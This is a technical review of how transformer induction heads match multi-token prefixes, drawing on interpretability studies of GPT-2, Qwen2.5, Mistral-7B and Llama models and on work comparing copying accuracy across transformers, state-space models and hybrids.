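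In the causal scrubbing test, much of the remaining gap came from three first-layer heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Their attention varies from text to text, but their output is almost the same as if they attended only to the current position. Treating them as if they did raised the share from 76% to 86%.

Allowing for irregularities in the previous-token head brought it to 89%. At the position after "a", for example, that head attends two places back, so the position stores the word before the article instead of the article. Even a match that relies on this one head can therefore skip a token.

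### How far back a two-layer model can match

*Induction head circuits for longer sequences*, a blog post about another two-layer attention-only model, tests longer matches more directly. Its sequences have the form A X B ... C X D ... A X, where each letter is a random token. Both B and D have followed X, so only the A before the final X indicates that B should come next. Longer versions replace X with several shared tokens, which moves A further back.

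| Tokens that must match to favour B | Probability of B | Probability of D | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.064 | 0.001 | 6.13 |
| 2 | 0.065 | 0.013 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.049 | −0.14 |

The model favours B on average as long as the deciding token is one of the last four. The induction head also slightly favours later tokens, and therefore D. This makes the test somewhat harder and could explain the negative value in the last row.

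The post uses activation patching to find the heads involved. Replacing the last A with C should switch the prediction from B to D, and restoring the original output of one head at a time shows which heads return the prediction to B. For two-token matches, the previous-token head and another first-layer head both matter. This other head spreads its attention over the last four or five tokens, with a peak two tokens back. For matches of three or four tokens, it is the most important head in its layer.

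This test covers only the query side, because the two versions of the sequence are identical up to the final prefix. The keys must hold matching information for the circuit to work, but the post infers this without testing it separately.

A head that averages several tokens may lose their order. In another test, the sequence ended in Y A X. Earlier, X had been followed twice by B, after A Y X, and twice by Y, after C X. A matcher that respected order would match only X in both cases, so it would not favour B. The model's logit for B was 5.61 higher than for Y, which suggests that it matched the same tokens in a different order. The post presents this single pattern as suggestive, not conclusive. A similar problem arises when lag heads write to the same part of the vector.

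### Two induction heads in one layer

Language models usually have many induction heads, which would be redundant if they all did the same thing. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) looked for a difference between two induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5, in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads.

They began with sparse autoencoders, small separate networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Ideally, each direction, or feature, stands for something recognisable. For example, one feature in another small model is active when the current token appeared earlier in the text and was followed by "board".

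The researchers trained an autoencoder on the joined outputs of all 12 heads in each layer. The direction $d_i$ of feature i therefore divides into 12 parts, one per head, and the length of each part indicates how much that head contributes:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

Here $h_{i,k}$ is the share of head k. For each head, the researchers examined the ten features with the largest shares. Head 5.1's top ten included "long induction" features, which were active when at least two preceding tokens matched. Both heads had a feature that predicted a hyphen. The strongest example had four matching preceding tokens for head 5.1 and only one for head 5.5.

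Ten features per head can suggest a hypothesis but not establish it, so the researchers ran four checks without the autoencoder.

| Check | Head 5.1 | Head 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the successor in random sequences, one-token match | under 0.3 | about 0.7 |
| The same, longer matches | over 0.7 | somewhat higher |
| Direct effect on the correct token's logit as the match lengthens | rises sharply | roughly constant |
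| Matches that attract attention in ordinary text | mostly two or more tokens | mostly one token |
| Attention after cutting a long match to one token | falls from 0.55 to 0.05 | remains at 0.43 |

The random sequences repeated a prefix of varying length and the token that followed it. The induction score is a head's average attention to that token. Both heads' scores increased with longer prefixes, but head 5.1's score jumped when the prefix reached two tokens. However, such sequences are unlike anything the model normally processes.

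Attention alone doesn't show that a head affects the prediction. Direct logit attribution measures part of that effect by converting one head's output into token scores (logits), using the same final conversion the model uses. Head 5.1's contribution to the correct token's logit rose sharply with longer prefixes, so its additional attention did produce more copying.

The measure leaves out what later layers do with the output, which can matter for induction heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences with the right name and found that the induction heads' keys affected the answer through two later groups of heads.

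The difference between the heads appears in ordinary text as well as in artificial sequences. The researchers took a random sample of ordinary text and kept the cases where a head gave some token an attention weight of at least 0.3, ignoring the start token, then counted how many preceding tokens matched. The result held for a range of thresholds.

The last check gives the strongest evidence. The researchers found long matches in the training data and replaced the second-to-last token of the matching prefix with a random one. The newest token still matched, but head 5.1 almost stopped attending to the successor, while head 5.5 kept an average score of 0.43. Because the texts were otherwise unchanged, a difference in the kinds of text the two heads respond to could not easily explain this result.

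### Different rules or different thresholds

The checks show that head 5.1 needs more evidence than head 5.5 before it attends to a successor. They don't determine whether head 5.5 ignores older tokens or doesn't need them. Both heads could use the same matching rule and differ only in how strongly the start token competes for attention.

Suppose each matching token adds β to the score of a successor, the start token has a score of κ, and no other position matters. With m matching tokens, the attention on the successor is

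$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\kappa - m\beta}}.$$

| Head | β | κ | One token matches | Two tokens match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resembling 5.1 | 3 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Resembling 5.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

These made-up values reproduce the main pattern in the random sequences, even though both heads have the same match weight. A β of 3 is also plausible for head 5.1. Its average attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, which lowers the odds by a factor of about 23 and would require a β of about 3.1. This estimate is rough because averages over many texts don't convert exactly into odds.

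Under this account, head 5.5 would behave like a long-prefix head whenever a text contained matches of different lengths. If one successor followed a two-token match and another followed a one-token match, a β of 3 would give the first about 20 times as much attention. A head that compared only one token would give both equal attention.

The published checks are inconclusive because random sequences from a vocabulary as large as GPT-2's rarely contain such competing matches, and the check with shortened prefixes measured attention to only one successor. Sequences like A X B ... C X D ... A X would be a suitable test for head 5.5.

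Kissane and colleagues contrast their two specialised heads with the Redwood model, where they describe both induction heads as using long prefixes. The path patching percentages for the longer window don't establish this, because they treat heads 1.5 and 1.6 together, and one of them could account for most of the gain.

### Where the second token might come from

The GPT-2 study did not trace how head 5.1 receives the older token. Two known previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, could form the chain described earlier. *Interpretability in the Wild* found that these two heads had the largest effects on the keys of the model's induction heads. This result is consistent with a chain, but each head could also supply the same preceding token independently.

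The same study looked for heads that influenced the induction heads' queries and found no significant effect. This is only weak evidence against longer matches. A two-token match needs the preceding token on the query side, but the task did not require such a match. In a typical sentence, "After John and Mary went to the store, John gave ...", the first "John" follows "After" and the second follows a comma, so only the name itself matches. Repeating the search on text with two-token matches, particularly for head 5.1, would be more informative.

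Even head 5.5's one-token match may be inexact. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits GPT-2 small's weight matrices into simpler components and examines a case where head 5.5 attends from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". The two components that contributed most represented names in the query and, in the key, tokens that followed a name. Editing these components removed the induction pattern.

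These sentences contain two names, so a match on "any name" would also favour the word after the other name. Something specific to "John" probably contributes as well. The researchers found no separate component for tokens after "John" with this method, but they suggest that a finer decomposition might reveal one.

### Other roles and other models

"Long-prefix head" probably describes only part of what head 5.1 does. Kissane's group examined all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and found only 14 whose ten main features were all closely related. The 14 include another induction head, 6.9, but not 5.1 or 5.5. The group estimates that about 90% of the heads have at least two unrelated roles. A head's matching can also change within a text, as *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* reports for induction heads in Qwen2.5.

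The group repeated the random-sequence check on GPT-2 Medium, a larger model in the same family, and saw signs of both long-prefix and ordinary induction heads. The check measured only attention, so it is weak evidence that the division of labour between the two kinds of head extends beyond GPT-2 small.

Longer matches also help in masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. In *Induction in Both Directions* (2026), some first-layer heads attend from a hidden token to the token before it and others to the token after it. Including matches two places away nearly doubled the models' induction score, because the extra context focused the induction heads' attention on the right source.

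*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* reports the broadest survey so far, covering all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from novels. It compares a head's attention to the token after an earlier match with the head's average attention at the same distance. Over all heads, the ratio was 1.71 after a one-token match, 3.80 after a two-token match and 4.6 after longer ones.

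Of the 107 heads with a ratio of at least 3 after a one-token match, 101 attended at least 1.5 times as strongly after longer matches, five attended about as strongly, and one attended less strongly. Heads that respond to a single token and ignore the rest of the prefix therefore seem to be rare in Mistral-7B. The survey can't be used to estimate how common heads like 5.1 are, because selecting heads by their response to one-token matches would leave out those that need a two-token match.

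## Context-dependent induction in larger language models

The survey of Mistral-7B measured attention without switching any heads off. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, by Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, tests whether induction heads can pick the right successor when the current token has had several, and removes earlier heads to find which ones they depend on. The main models have 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, about 4 to 24 times as many as GPT-2 small. Their later induction heads pick the right successor, and removing certain earlier heads mostly destroys that ability. It is less clear how much of this ability is longer-prefix matching, since other cues could produce many of the same results.

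### Shuffled orders of the same tokens

The researchers choose a few random tokens, fix several orders of them, and build a long sequence by repeating these orders at random. They call each copy of an order a chunk. Suppose there are four tokens and three orders: a b c d, c a d b and d c b a. The token after c is d in the first order, a in the second and b in the third, so matching only c leaves three candidates. Matching the preceding token as well often leaves only one. Within a chunk, b c is always followed by d, and d c by b.

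The actual sequences arrange eight tokens in four different orders. Each order occurs eight times as an eight-token chunk, for 256 tokens in total. The first token of a chunk is hard to predict because the next order is random, but most of the others can be predicted from the order. The researchers call these second-order sequences, where "second-order" refers to a level of hierarchy, not to the number of tokens that matter for prediction.

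Third-order sequences add another level by also ordering the chunks. Four tokens in four orders give four kinds of chunk, and the chunks follow one another in four fixed arrangements. Each arrangement occurs eight times, for a total of 512 tokens. At the end of a chunk, the model now has to predict how the next one begins, which depends on the arrangement.

### Adaptive and static heads

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. All three learned to predict both kinds of sequence from the context alone, even though the sequences look nothing like ordinary text.

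The researchers found the induction heads with the standard test on repeated random tokens, then checked which successors each head attended to. On second-order sequences, the right successor is in an earlier chunk that has the same order. On third-order sequences, they counted only the predictable transitions between chunks and required the successor to come from the same arrangement.

In every model, several induction heads increasingly attended to the right successors as the sequence went on. The researchers call these heads adaptive. They were in later layers, while earlier layers had static heads, which attended to successors from any order.

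Saanum and Schulz (2025) had earlier found differences even within one layer, in *Not all induction heads are created equal*. They gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model a phrase from *Richard III* seven times in a row. In layer 15, one induction head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another mostly to the first, and a third to all of them about equally. When the researchers scrambled the third repetition, two heads almost stopped attending to it. Longer matching would explain this, because scrambling keeps the tokens but breaks up most of the adjacent pairs.

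A fixed rule could produce the same improvement, although the word "adaptive" suggests that a head changes its rule as it reads. In another test, Saanum and Schulz repeated three scrambled versions of the phrase in random order. One head at first spread its attention over all the versions and later settled on the matching ones. The researchers suggest that the head learns, perhaps from prediction errors. However, a head with fixed match weights would also have to start with partial matches, because a version has no full match until its second appearance.

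The same applies to the longer sequences. With 32 chunks and four orders, all the orders have appeared after about seven chunks on average. If match weights are fixed, the share of attention on full matches depends on the proportions of full and partial matches, so this share should level off at about that point. Continued improvement long afterwards would be better evidence of learning.

Ablations show that the models need their induction heads for this task. Without them, the two smaller models fell to chance and the largest did much worse. Removing the same number of randomly chosen non-induction heads had little or no effect. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in several open models. When a token recurs, these models tend to predict whatever followed it before. Removing heads with high induction scores weakened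 this tendency much more than removing random heads did. Neither result shows how many tokens the heads match.

### Context-matching heads

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues next looked for heads that could supply the adaptive heads with context. They trained a linear probe on each head's output, averaged over a chunk, to detect whether the chunk had the same order as the one before it. On second-order sequences, the probes were more than 90% accurate for several heads, where chance is 50%. Probes for the third-order arrangements were less accurate, but they improved with model size and worked best on heads in later layers. The researchers call the heads with high probe scores context-matching heads.

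One of them is head 13-4 (layer 13, head 4) of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which attends from each token to the one before. In the next layer, induction head 14-3 attends to successors of the current token in the correct context. When the researchers set the output of 13-4 to zero, 14-3 still attended mostly to successors of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to single out those from the correct context.

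This result separates finding successors from choosing among them. If 13-4 supplied the single preceding token that a basic induction head needs, 14-3 should have stopped finding successors altogether. Another head probably supplies that token, and 13-4 adds information from further back. The researchers propose a chain of previous-token heads, in which 13-4 would pass on tokens that earlier heads had copied.

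Head 14-8 attends to the preceding token and several before it, and its output also allowed the probe to exceed 90%. An equal average of the last eight tokens would not help at the end of a chunk, because every chunk contains the same eight. The head must therefore cover fewer tokens or preserve some information about order. It could support matches on several tokens, but the evidence is weaker than for 13-4 because the researchers ablated 14-8 only together with other heads.

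In that broader test, they zeroed every head with a probe score above 85%. Prediction accuracy fell sharply in all three models, and the induction heads attended to the right context less often. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads with low probe scores did much less damage, and almost none in the smallest model. Ablating all the high-scoring heads is less selective than ablating 13-4, because it may also remove previous-token heads that one-token matching requires.

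The researchers repeated part of the work on Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-0.6B. All four models had adaptive and context-matching heads, and the broad ablation again impaired both the predictions and the induction heads' selection of context. The researchers did not repeat the single-head ablation, so the cleanest evidence that a head can fail to select the right context and still find successors comes from one pair of heads in one model.

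### What short matches can explain

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues argue that the models represent latent contexts, meaning which order or arrangement the current tokens belong to. But a head that compares only the last two or three tokens would also choose the right successor most of the time.

A pair of adjacent tokens from one order appears in each of the other orders with probability 1/8. Eight tokens have 8! possible orders, and 7! of them contain the pair, because the pair then counts as a single item. For three adjacent tokens, the probability is 6!/8!, or 1/56. The table shows what these probabilities imply for four orders.

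| Tokens that must match | Chance that another order contains them | Chance that none of the other three does | Attention on the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 25% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 67% | 83% |
| 3 | 1/56 | 95% | 97% |
| 4 | 1/336 | 99% | over 99% |

The last column assumes that the matching tokens all lie within the current chunk, that the four orders have occurred equally often, and that the head divides its attention equally among exact matches. It ignores the occasional match that straddles two chunks. Under these simplifications, going from one token to two accounts for most of the possible improvement. A head that attends to the right order 80% of the time could be matching only two tokens.

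The ablation of 13-4 also fits this simpler account. The researchers give a chance level of 33% for that experiment, which implies three orders. If 13-4 supplies the token two places back, removing it leaves a one-token match, which should perform at about chance. Ablating a head that carried a label for the current order would produce the same result, since the ablation removes everything the head writes.

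The probe results are also consistent with both accounts. The probes detect whether the current chunk repeats the previous one, not which order it has. All eight tokens match those eight places back when a chunk repeats, but on average only one does when the order changes. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting that a long stretch of text has just repeated, without any label for the order. The researchers also averaged each head's output over the whole chunk, so the probes could use information from the chunk's last tokens. High accuracy doesn't show that the information was available early enough to help with the first few predictions, or that the model used it.

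Third-order sequences provide better evidence that some heads do more than match short prefixes. Their chunks have four tokens, and every arrangement contains each kind of chunk once. The last four tokens at the end of a chunk are therefore the same in all four arrangements, so a match on up to four tokens would put at most about a quarter of the attention on the right one. The heads that met the stricter criterion must have used information from further back.

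A longer literal match could still provide some of that information. An eight-token match would also cover the preceding chunk and, by the same kind of calculation, would put about 70% of the attention in the right place when both chunks belong to the same arrangement. One useful test would be whether these heads do better than that. Another test would be to replace the second-to-last token of the prefix, as Kissane's group did for GPT-2's long-prefix head. A two-token match would then fail, but a model that had already inferred the order from earlier tokens should still find the right context.

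### Cues outside the prefix

Ordinary sentences can separate literal prefix matching from context sensitivity more clearly. In literal prefix matching, a head detects whether the tokens just before two positions are the same. Context sensitivity is broader and includes any use of surrounding text to choose among successors.

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model a text about seeing the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. The text ends "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". The adaptive head 19-3 attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while the static head 2-3 attended about equally to both.

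The word "Alamo" determines the answer here, but it isn't part of a matching prefix. The three occurrences of "San" follow "visited", "and" and "liked", so only "San" itself matches, and it matches both cities. A longer window before "Antonio" would not help, because "Alamo" first appears after "Antonio" and so can't affect the vector there. The model must either have learned that the Alamo is in San Antonio or connect the two at a later position, for example when "Alamo" appears again.

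A match with gaps could help slightly, because "I" comes two places before "San" in both "I visited San" and "I liked San". This favours "Antonio" if the model treats both instances of "I" as the same token. The researchers tested 16 texts, each with the two options in both orders, which should largely cancel such coincidences. Over these 32 prompts, adaptive heads again favoured the correct word and static heads did not.

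In one of the texts, a longer match even gives the wrong prediction. A tennis player practised her backhand yesterday, so today she works on "her back...", where the sensible continuation is "spin". Both earlier occurrences of "her back" are followed by "hand", so a strict two-token match would predict "hand" again. In another text, the model must predict which of two invented planets a sun-lover would visit, which it cannot do from stored knowledge. A head that chooses correctly in such cases is using context in a way that prefix matching does not explain.

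These prompts don't show where that choice originates, because the researchers measured attention on them but did no ablations. By layer 19, the vector at the last "San" may already contain information about the expected city, and the head's attention could reflect that information.

In other sentences, word order matters a great deal. In *France or Spain or Germany or France*, Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026) examined texts in which Mary will study philosophy in France or Spain, or mathematics in Germany or France. A second sentence lists the countries and stops after "Germany or". In Llama-2-7b, nine important induction heads attended strongly to the second "France" of the first sentence. They attended to that "France" much less when the first sentence had "France or Germany" instead of "Germany or France".

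A two-token match predicts this difference because "Germany or" leads to "France" in the original sentence but has no earlier match in the reversed one. By exchanging internal vectors, Boguraev and colleagues also found that each "France" carries information about its own subject. The heads may use that information too, but meaning alone would not explain why they are so sensitive to order. Order had no significant effect on human participants who completed similar sentences.

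Both kinds of cue seem to matter in longer texts. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* identifies 16 heads in Mistral-7B that read from earlier occurrences of the current token, and compares them with a rule that picks the occurrence with the longest matching prefix. On passages from novels, the heads and the rule chose the same occurrence about half the time. In about a tenth of cases, the heads' choice led to the model's top prediction and the rule's choice did not. In these cases, the token before the heads' chosen occurrence usually differed from the token before the current one. For "to pay the", for example, the heads drew on "to tell the coach" from the preceding scene.

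Selecting cases where the rule failed makes low overlap more likely, and the paper doesn't measure how common such occurrences are in general. Most of the same heads attend more strongly to longer matches when the text contains them, so they seem to combine prefix matching with other information.

### Matching meaning and copying whole words

Some heads compare sounds or meanings instead of tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a study of attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, found that early induction heads often match literally and that those in middle layers match more loosely. In a poem, one head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The query and key both represent the vowel sound, and the head copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would. Other heads match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". As with static and adaptive heads,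 the less literal heads come later.

Literal and looser matches can also add to the attention score in the same heads. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave the same model a text about "Aunt Mary Sue" that ends in "Aunt Mary", and the model continued with "Sue", which looks like a two-token match. They split the attention scores into contributions from pairs of one query feature and one key feature. One contribution came from "Mary" in the query and "token after Mary" in the key. Another came from a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle, which was active in both the query and the key.

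The two contributions add to the score separately, much like the match weights of two agreeing tokens. But the second depends on a category, so an earlier "Uncle" could presumably activate the same feature. A test that only lengthened the matching prefix would not distinguish this category match from a literal match on "Aunt". In a simpler prompt about Aunt Sally, Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead, so the feature affects the output.

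Heads that copy whole words also differ from n-gram heads in where they attend. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which attend to the next token to be copied, from concept induction heads, which attend to the end of the next word. If the next word is "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", a token head attends to "window" and a concept head attends to "ane".

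The researchers found the concept heads by transferring each head's output from a text that contained a repeated name to one that did not. They took the output from the position just before the name's first token and measured whether the transfer raised the probability of the second token once the first was in place. This test measures how much a head copies once it has found a match, so it does not show that the head needs a longer prefix to find one.

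In Llama-2-7b, removing the concept heads impaired the model's ability to translate and produce synonyms, but it could still copy text literally. After the token heads were removed instead, the model could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense. With 32 token heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated word for word.

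## The effect of longer matches on copying accuracy

To copy a passage, a model has to track its position in the original. A matching head can do this by finding where the last few copied tokens occur in the original. If those tokens occur in two places and are followed by different tokens in each, the copy can jump from one place to the other.

A model that copies the string A B C D A B E F by matching the last two tokens can make a mistake after A B, which is followed by C in one place and E in another. If it writes E the first time, it skips the four tokens C D A B, and if it writes C the second time, it repeats them. Matching three tokens settles the second choice, because D A B occurs only once and is followed by E. The first A B has no token before it, so the model needs another way to choose C there.

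### Chance matches in random text

Suppose a text consists of T tokens, each drawn at random from V equally likely symbols. Tokens from two different places agree with probability 1/V, so m consecutive tokens all agree with probability $1/V^m$. With about T places to check, the expected number of chance matches for one prediction is

$$E \approx \frac{T}{V^m}.$$

In a sequence of 300 random letters from an alphabet of 26, a one-token prefix has on average 11.5 chance matches, a two-token prefix 0.44, and a three-token prefix 0.017. A head that matches only one token and divides its attention equally among the chance matches and the one true match therefore puts less than a tenth of it on the correct position.

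A perfect copy is harder because all 300 predictions have to be right. The string has about $T^2/2$ pairs of positions, so the expected number of repeated m-token runs is about $T^2/(2V^m)$. The probability that there are none is roughly $e^{-T^2/(2V^m)}$.

| Tokens matched (m) | Chance matches per prediction | Repeated runs in the string | Probability of no repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 | 1,731 | 0 |
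| 2 | 0.44 | 67 | under 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 2.6 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.0007 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.00003 | 0.004 | 0.996 |

Matching three tokens is nearly always enough for a single prediction, but only about one string in 13 has no repeated run of three letters. Each additional token in the match makes repeats 26 times rarer, so the string can be about five times as long with the same risk of a repeat.

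### Repetition in ordinary text

Natural text repeats far more than this, partly because some tokens are much more common than others. The chance that two places hold the same token is the sum of the squared token frequencies. A token that makes up 5% of a text contributes 0.0025 to that sum, over a hundred times the total for a vocabulary of 50,000 equally common tokens. Neighbouring tokens also depend on each other. Two places that share "at the end" will often both have "of" next, so lengthening the match removes fewer false candidates than the formula predicts.

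Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, examined 41.7 billion tokens of training text and found that in 31.7% of positions, the token and the one before it had already occurred as a pair in the same context. If all tokens in a 50,000-token vocabulary were equally likely, the figure for a context of about 2,000 tokens would be less than one in a million. The count includes repetition that helps a copying head, such as names, as well as common phrases that continue differently each time.

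### Copying by n-gram lookup

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024), the main study of copying by matching, proves that a two-layer transformer can copy any string in which no run of n tokens occurs twice, up to a length that grows exponentially with n.

Their construction is a variant of the parallel design, with averages in place of lag heads. Each first-layer head averages the last few tokens over a window of fixed length. If $h_t$ is the average of the last t tokens at position i, then

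$$(t+1)\,h_{t+1} - t\,h_t = x_{i-t},$$

so subtracting one window's total from the next isolates the token t places back. An MLP uses these differences to build the queries and keys for an n-token matching head in the second layer.

The first n tokens of the copy have no complete prefix to match, so the model copies them by position. It labels the first few positions of the original by their distance from the start token, and those of the copy by their distance from the marker that requests a copy. It then pairs positions with the same label. Once enough tokens are available, the model switches to matching prefixes.

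The error is at most the probability that the string contains a repeated run, which for random text is below $L^2/V^n$, where L is the string's length. With 26 letters, this bound stays under 1% for strings of up to about 340 letters when n = 5 and about 1.2 million when n = 10. The model's width only has to grow in proportion to n log V. The theorem covers lengths up to $V^n$, but for random text the bound reaches 1 at length $V^{n/2}$ and guarantees nothing from there on.

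### Signs of lookup in trained models

Jelassi and colleagues also trained 12-layer transformers with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 50 letters. The most successful version, which limited some heads to short windows as in the construction, copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

To find out how this model tracked its position in the text it was copying, the researchers overwrote part of each test string with a copy of another part. Accuracy stayed about the same when the duplicated run had up to four letters, and began to fall at five. Duplicates of either length should not affect a model that copies purely by position. A model that matches five tokens, however, can use the fifth letter to distinguish two identical runs of four, but cannot distinguish two identical runs of five this way.

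The researchers also calculated how often a perfect n-token matcher would succeed on random strings. The transformer's accuracy at different lengths was close to that of a five-token matcher. This fits the estimate above that about two-thirds of 1,000-letter strings contain a repeated run of four letters, but only about 4% contain one of five.

The value of five may partly reflect the architecture. The best model in the researchers' search had six windowed heads per layer, covering one to six tokens. In the two-layer construction, six windows are exactly enough for a five-token match. The trained model had 12 layers and could have combined windows to match more tokens, but longer matches would have helped little on random strings of this length. Both tests measure only outputs, so they indicate the length of the match but not which heads are responsible.

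### State-space models and hybrids

A transformer can look up any earlier token, whereas a state-space model such as Mamba compresses the text into a fixed-size state. Jelassi and colleagues prove that such a model miscopies more than half of random strings of L tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of size V, if its state has fewer than about L log₂ V bits. For 300 letters, this threshold is about 1,410 bits, far less than the 32,000 bits in a state of a thousand 32-bit numbers.

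Storage capacity alone therefore doesn't explain how poorly these models learned to copy. On strings of up to 300 letters, Mamba needed about 100 times as many training examples as the transformers. A Mamba model trained on strings of up to 50 letters dropped to zero accuracy on test strings only slightly longer.

Storage does matter in a related task, where the model receives a short run of tokens from a text and must return what followed it. When the run came after the text, Mamba did poorly on texts longer than its training texts because it had to remember the whole text. When the run came first, Mamba could ignore whatever didn't match, and it generalised perfectly to longer texts.

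The difference also appears in pretrained language models. The smallest Pythia transformer, with 410 million parameters, copied long passages more accurately than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, although Mamba models were slightly better than Pythia models of similar size at predicting ordinary text. Both kinds of model copied less accurately when the words were shuffled. Since shuffling breaks up common phrases, a model that relied only on matching should have copied the shuffled passages more accurately. The models probably also use their knowledge of language to choose among candidates.

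*Retrievit* (Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2026) found that hybrid models, which combine transformer and state-space layers, needed fewer examples than either transformers or state-space models to learn to return the three tokens after a given pair. Hybrids also generalised better to longer texts. The researchers then made the pair ambiguous by inserting it up to ten times, with a different continuation each time. Transformers and hybrids with alternating layers usually returned one of the valid continuations, and chose about evenly between earlier and later ones. Mamba2, a later version of the state-space model Mamba, often returned none of them when the given pair came after the text. When the given pair came first, Mamba2 chose the last continuation more than 80% of the time.

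### Repeated strings in large language models

In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5) to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 characters. The models copied random letters almost perfectly but made many more mistakes on long runs of the same letter. When asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 once wrote 79,984 characters.

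A string of identical letters, such as a run of b's, is an extreme case of an ambiguous prefix. Any prefix shorter than the string matches at almost every position in it, and nearly all of these matches are followed by another b. The head therefore predicts the right letter but gets almost no information about when to stop.

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, gradually varied the amount of repetition in the text to be copied. They repeated a block of 4 to 10 binary symbols up to a length of 1,000, then flipped symbols at random. In all three large models they tested this way, accuracy fell as more blocks were left unchanged. Repetition would not affect copying by position, so the result suggests that the models rely at least partly on matching.

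The researchers propose that models combine matching with tracking position. In a small transformer trained on binary strings of up to 100 symbols, some early attention went to markers around the string, which could indicate position, and some went to tokens a fixed distance back, as matching requires. On one string that the model failed to copy, the final head attended to the right place and also to wrong places at regular intervals. One attention map is weak evidence, but several of the researchers' models also copied random binary strings of this length perfectly, which is another reason to doubt that they used matching alone. With only two symbols, a five-token match would leave about three chance matches per prediction, and avoiding repeats in 99% of strings would take a match of about 19 tokens.

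Guo and colleagues compared ways of encoding position in six-layer transformers trained on strings of up to 2,000 letters, most of them repetitive. The table shows the share of strings close to 2,000 letters long on which the model got every prediction right, including the end marker. In the middle column, the strings had blocks of the same letter that averaged about 100 letters.

| Position encoding | Random letters | Blocks of repeated letters | One letter throughout |
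|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Short windows in some heads, as in *Repeat After Me* | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Penalty that grows with distance (ALiBi) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Rotation of queries and keys (RoPE) | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| Distance from a marker, in a two-layer model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Models using the encoding designed for n-gram lookup copied random strings perfectly but repetitive strings poorly, as expected if they copy by matching n-grams. Models using ALiBi or RoPE copied repetitive strings much better, so they cannot have relied on matching alone.

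The model in the last row was designed to copy by position. Its first layer can record each token's distance from the start of the original or the copy, as remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. The second layer can then find the corresponding position without comparing letters. The combination of remainders repeats every 5,005 positions, and accuracy on random strings fell from about 95% at 5,000 letters to under 1% at 5,008. This sudden drop is strong evidence that the model used the remainders.

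Wen and colleagues gave each token a row and column position, starting a new row after every line break. The original and the copy then line up by column, whatever their length. In a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, this raised copying accuracy on repetitive binary strings from 22% to 100% in a 1,000-token test. The advantage largely disappeared when another symbol replaced the line break, unless the model could learn where to start new rows.

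Copying can fail even when the match is unambiguous. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter models got worse at predicting the second half of a repeated random sequence as the sequence grew longer. At 2,048 tokens, one model did worse than a uniform guess. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, even one-token matches are almost always unique in such a sequence, so a longer match would hardly have helped.

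### The cost of requiring a longer match

A head that requires a long match fails more often when a text is repeated with changes. Suppose an earlier passage is A B C D E F G and the present one begins A B X D E F. A one-token matcher fails only after X. A three-token matcher fails after X, D and E, because each of those prefixes contains the changed token, and finds a match again at D E F. In general, one changed token prevents an exact m-token match for the next m predictions.

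If a fraction p of the tokens has changed at random, the true match survives with probability $(1-p)^m$. The table combines this probability with the chance matches for 300 random letters. It assumes that 5% of the letters have changed and that the head divides its attention equally among exact matches.

| Tokens matched | True match survives | Attention on the right place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 8% |
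| 2 | 90% | 73% |
| 3 | 86% | 85% |
| 4 | 81% | 81% |
| 5 | 77% | 77% |
| 10 | 60% | 60% |

Matching three tokens works best here. Beyond that, almost no chance matches are left to remove, so requiring a longer match only loses true ones. The best length would presumably be longer in ordinary text, where false matches are more common, and shorter if more tokens had changed.

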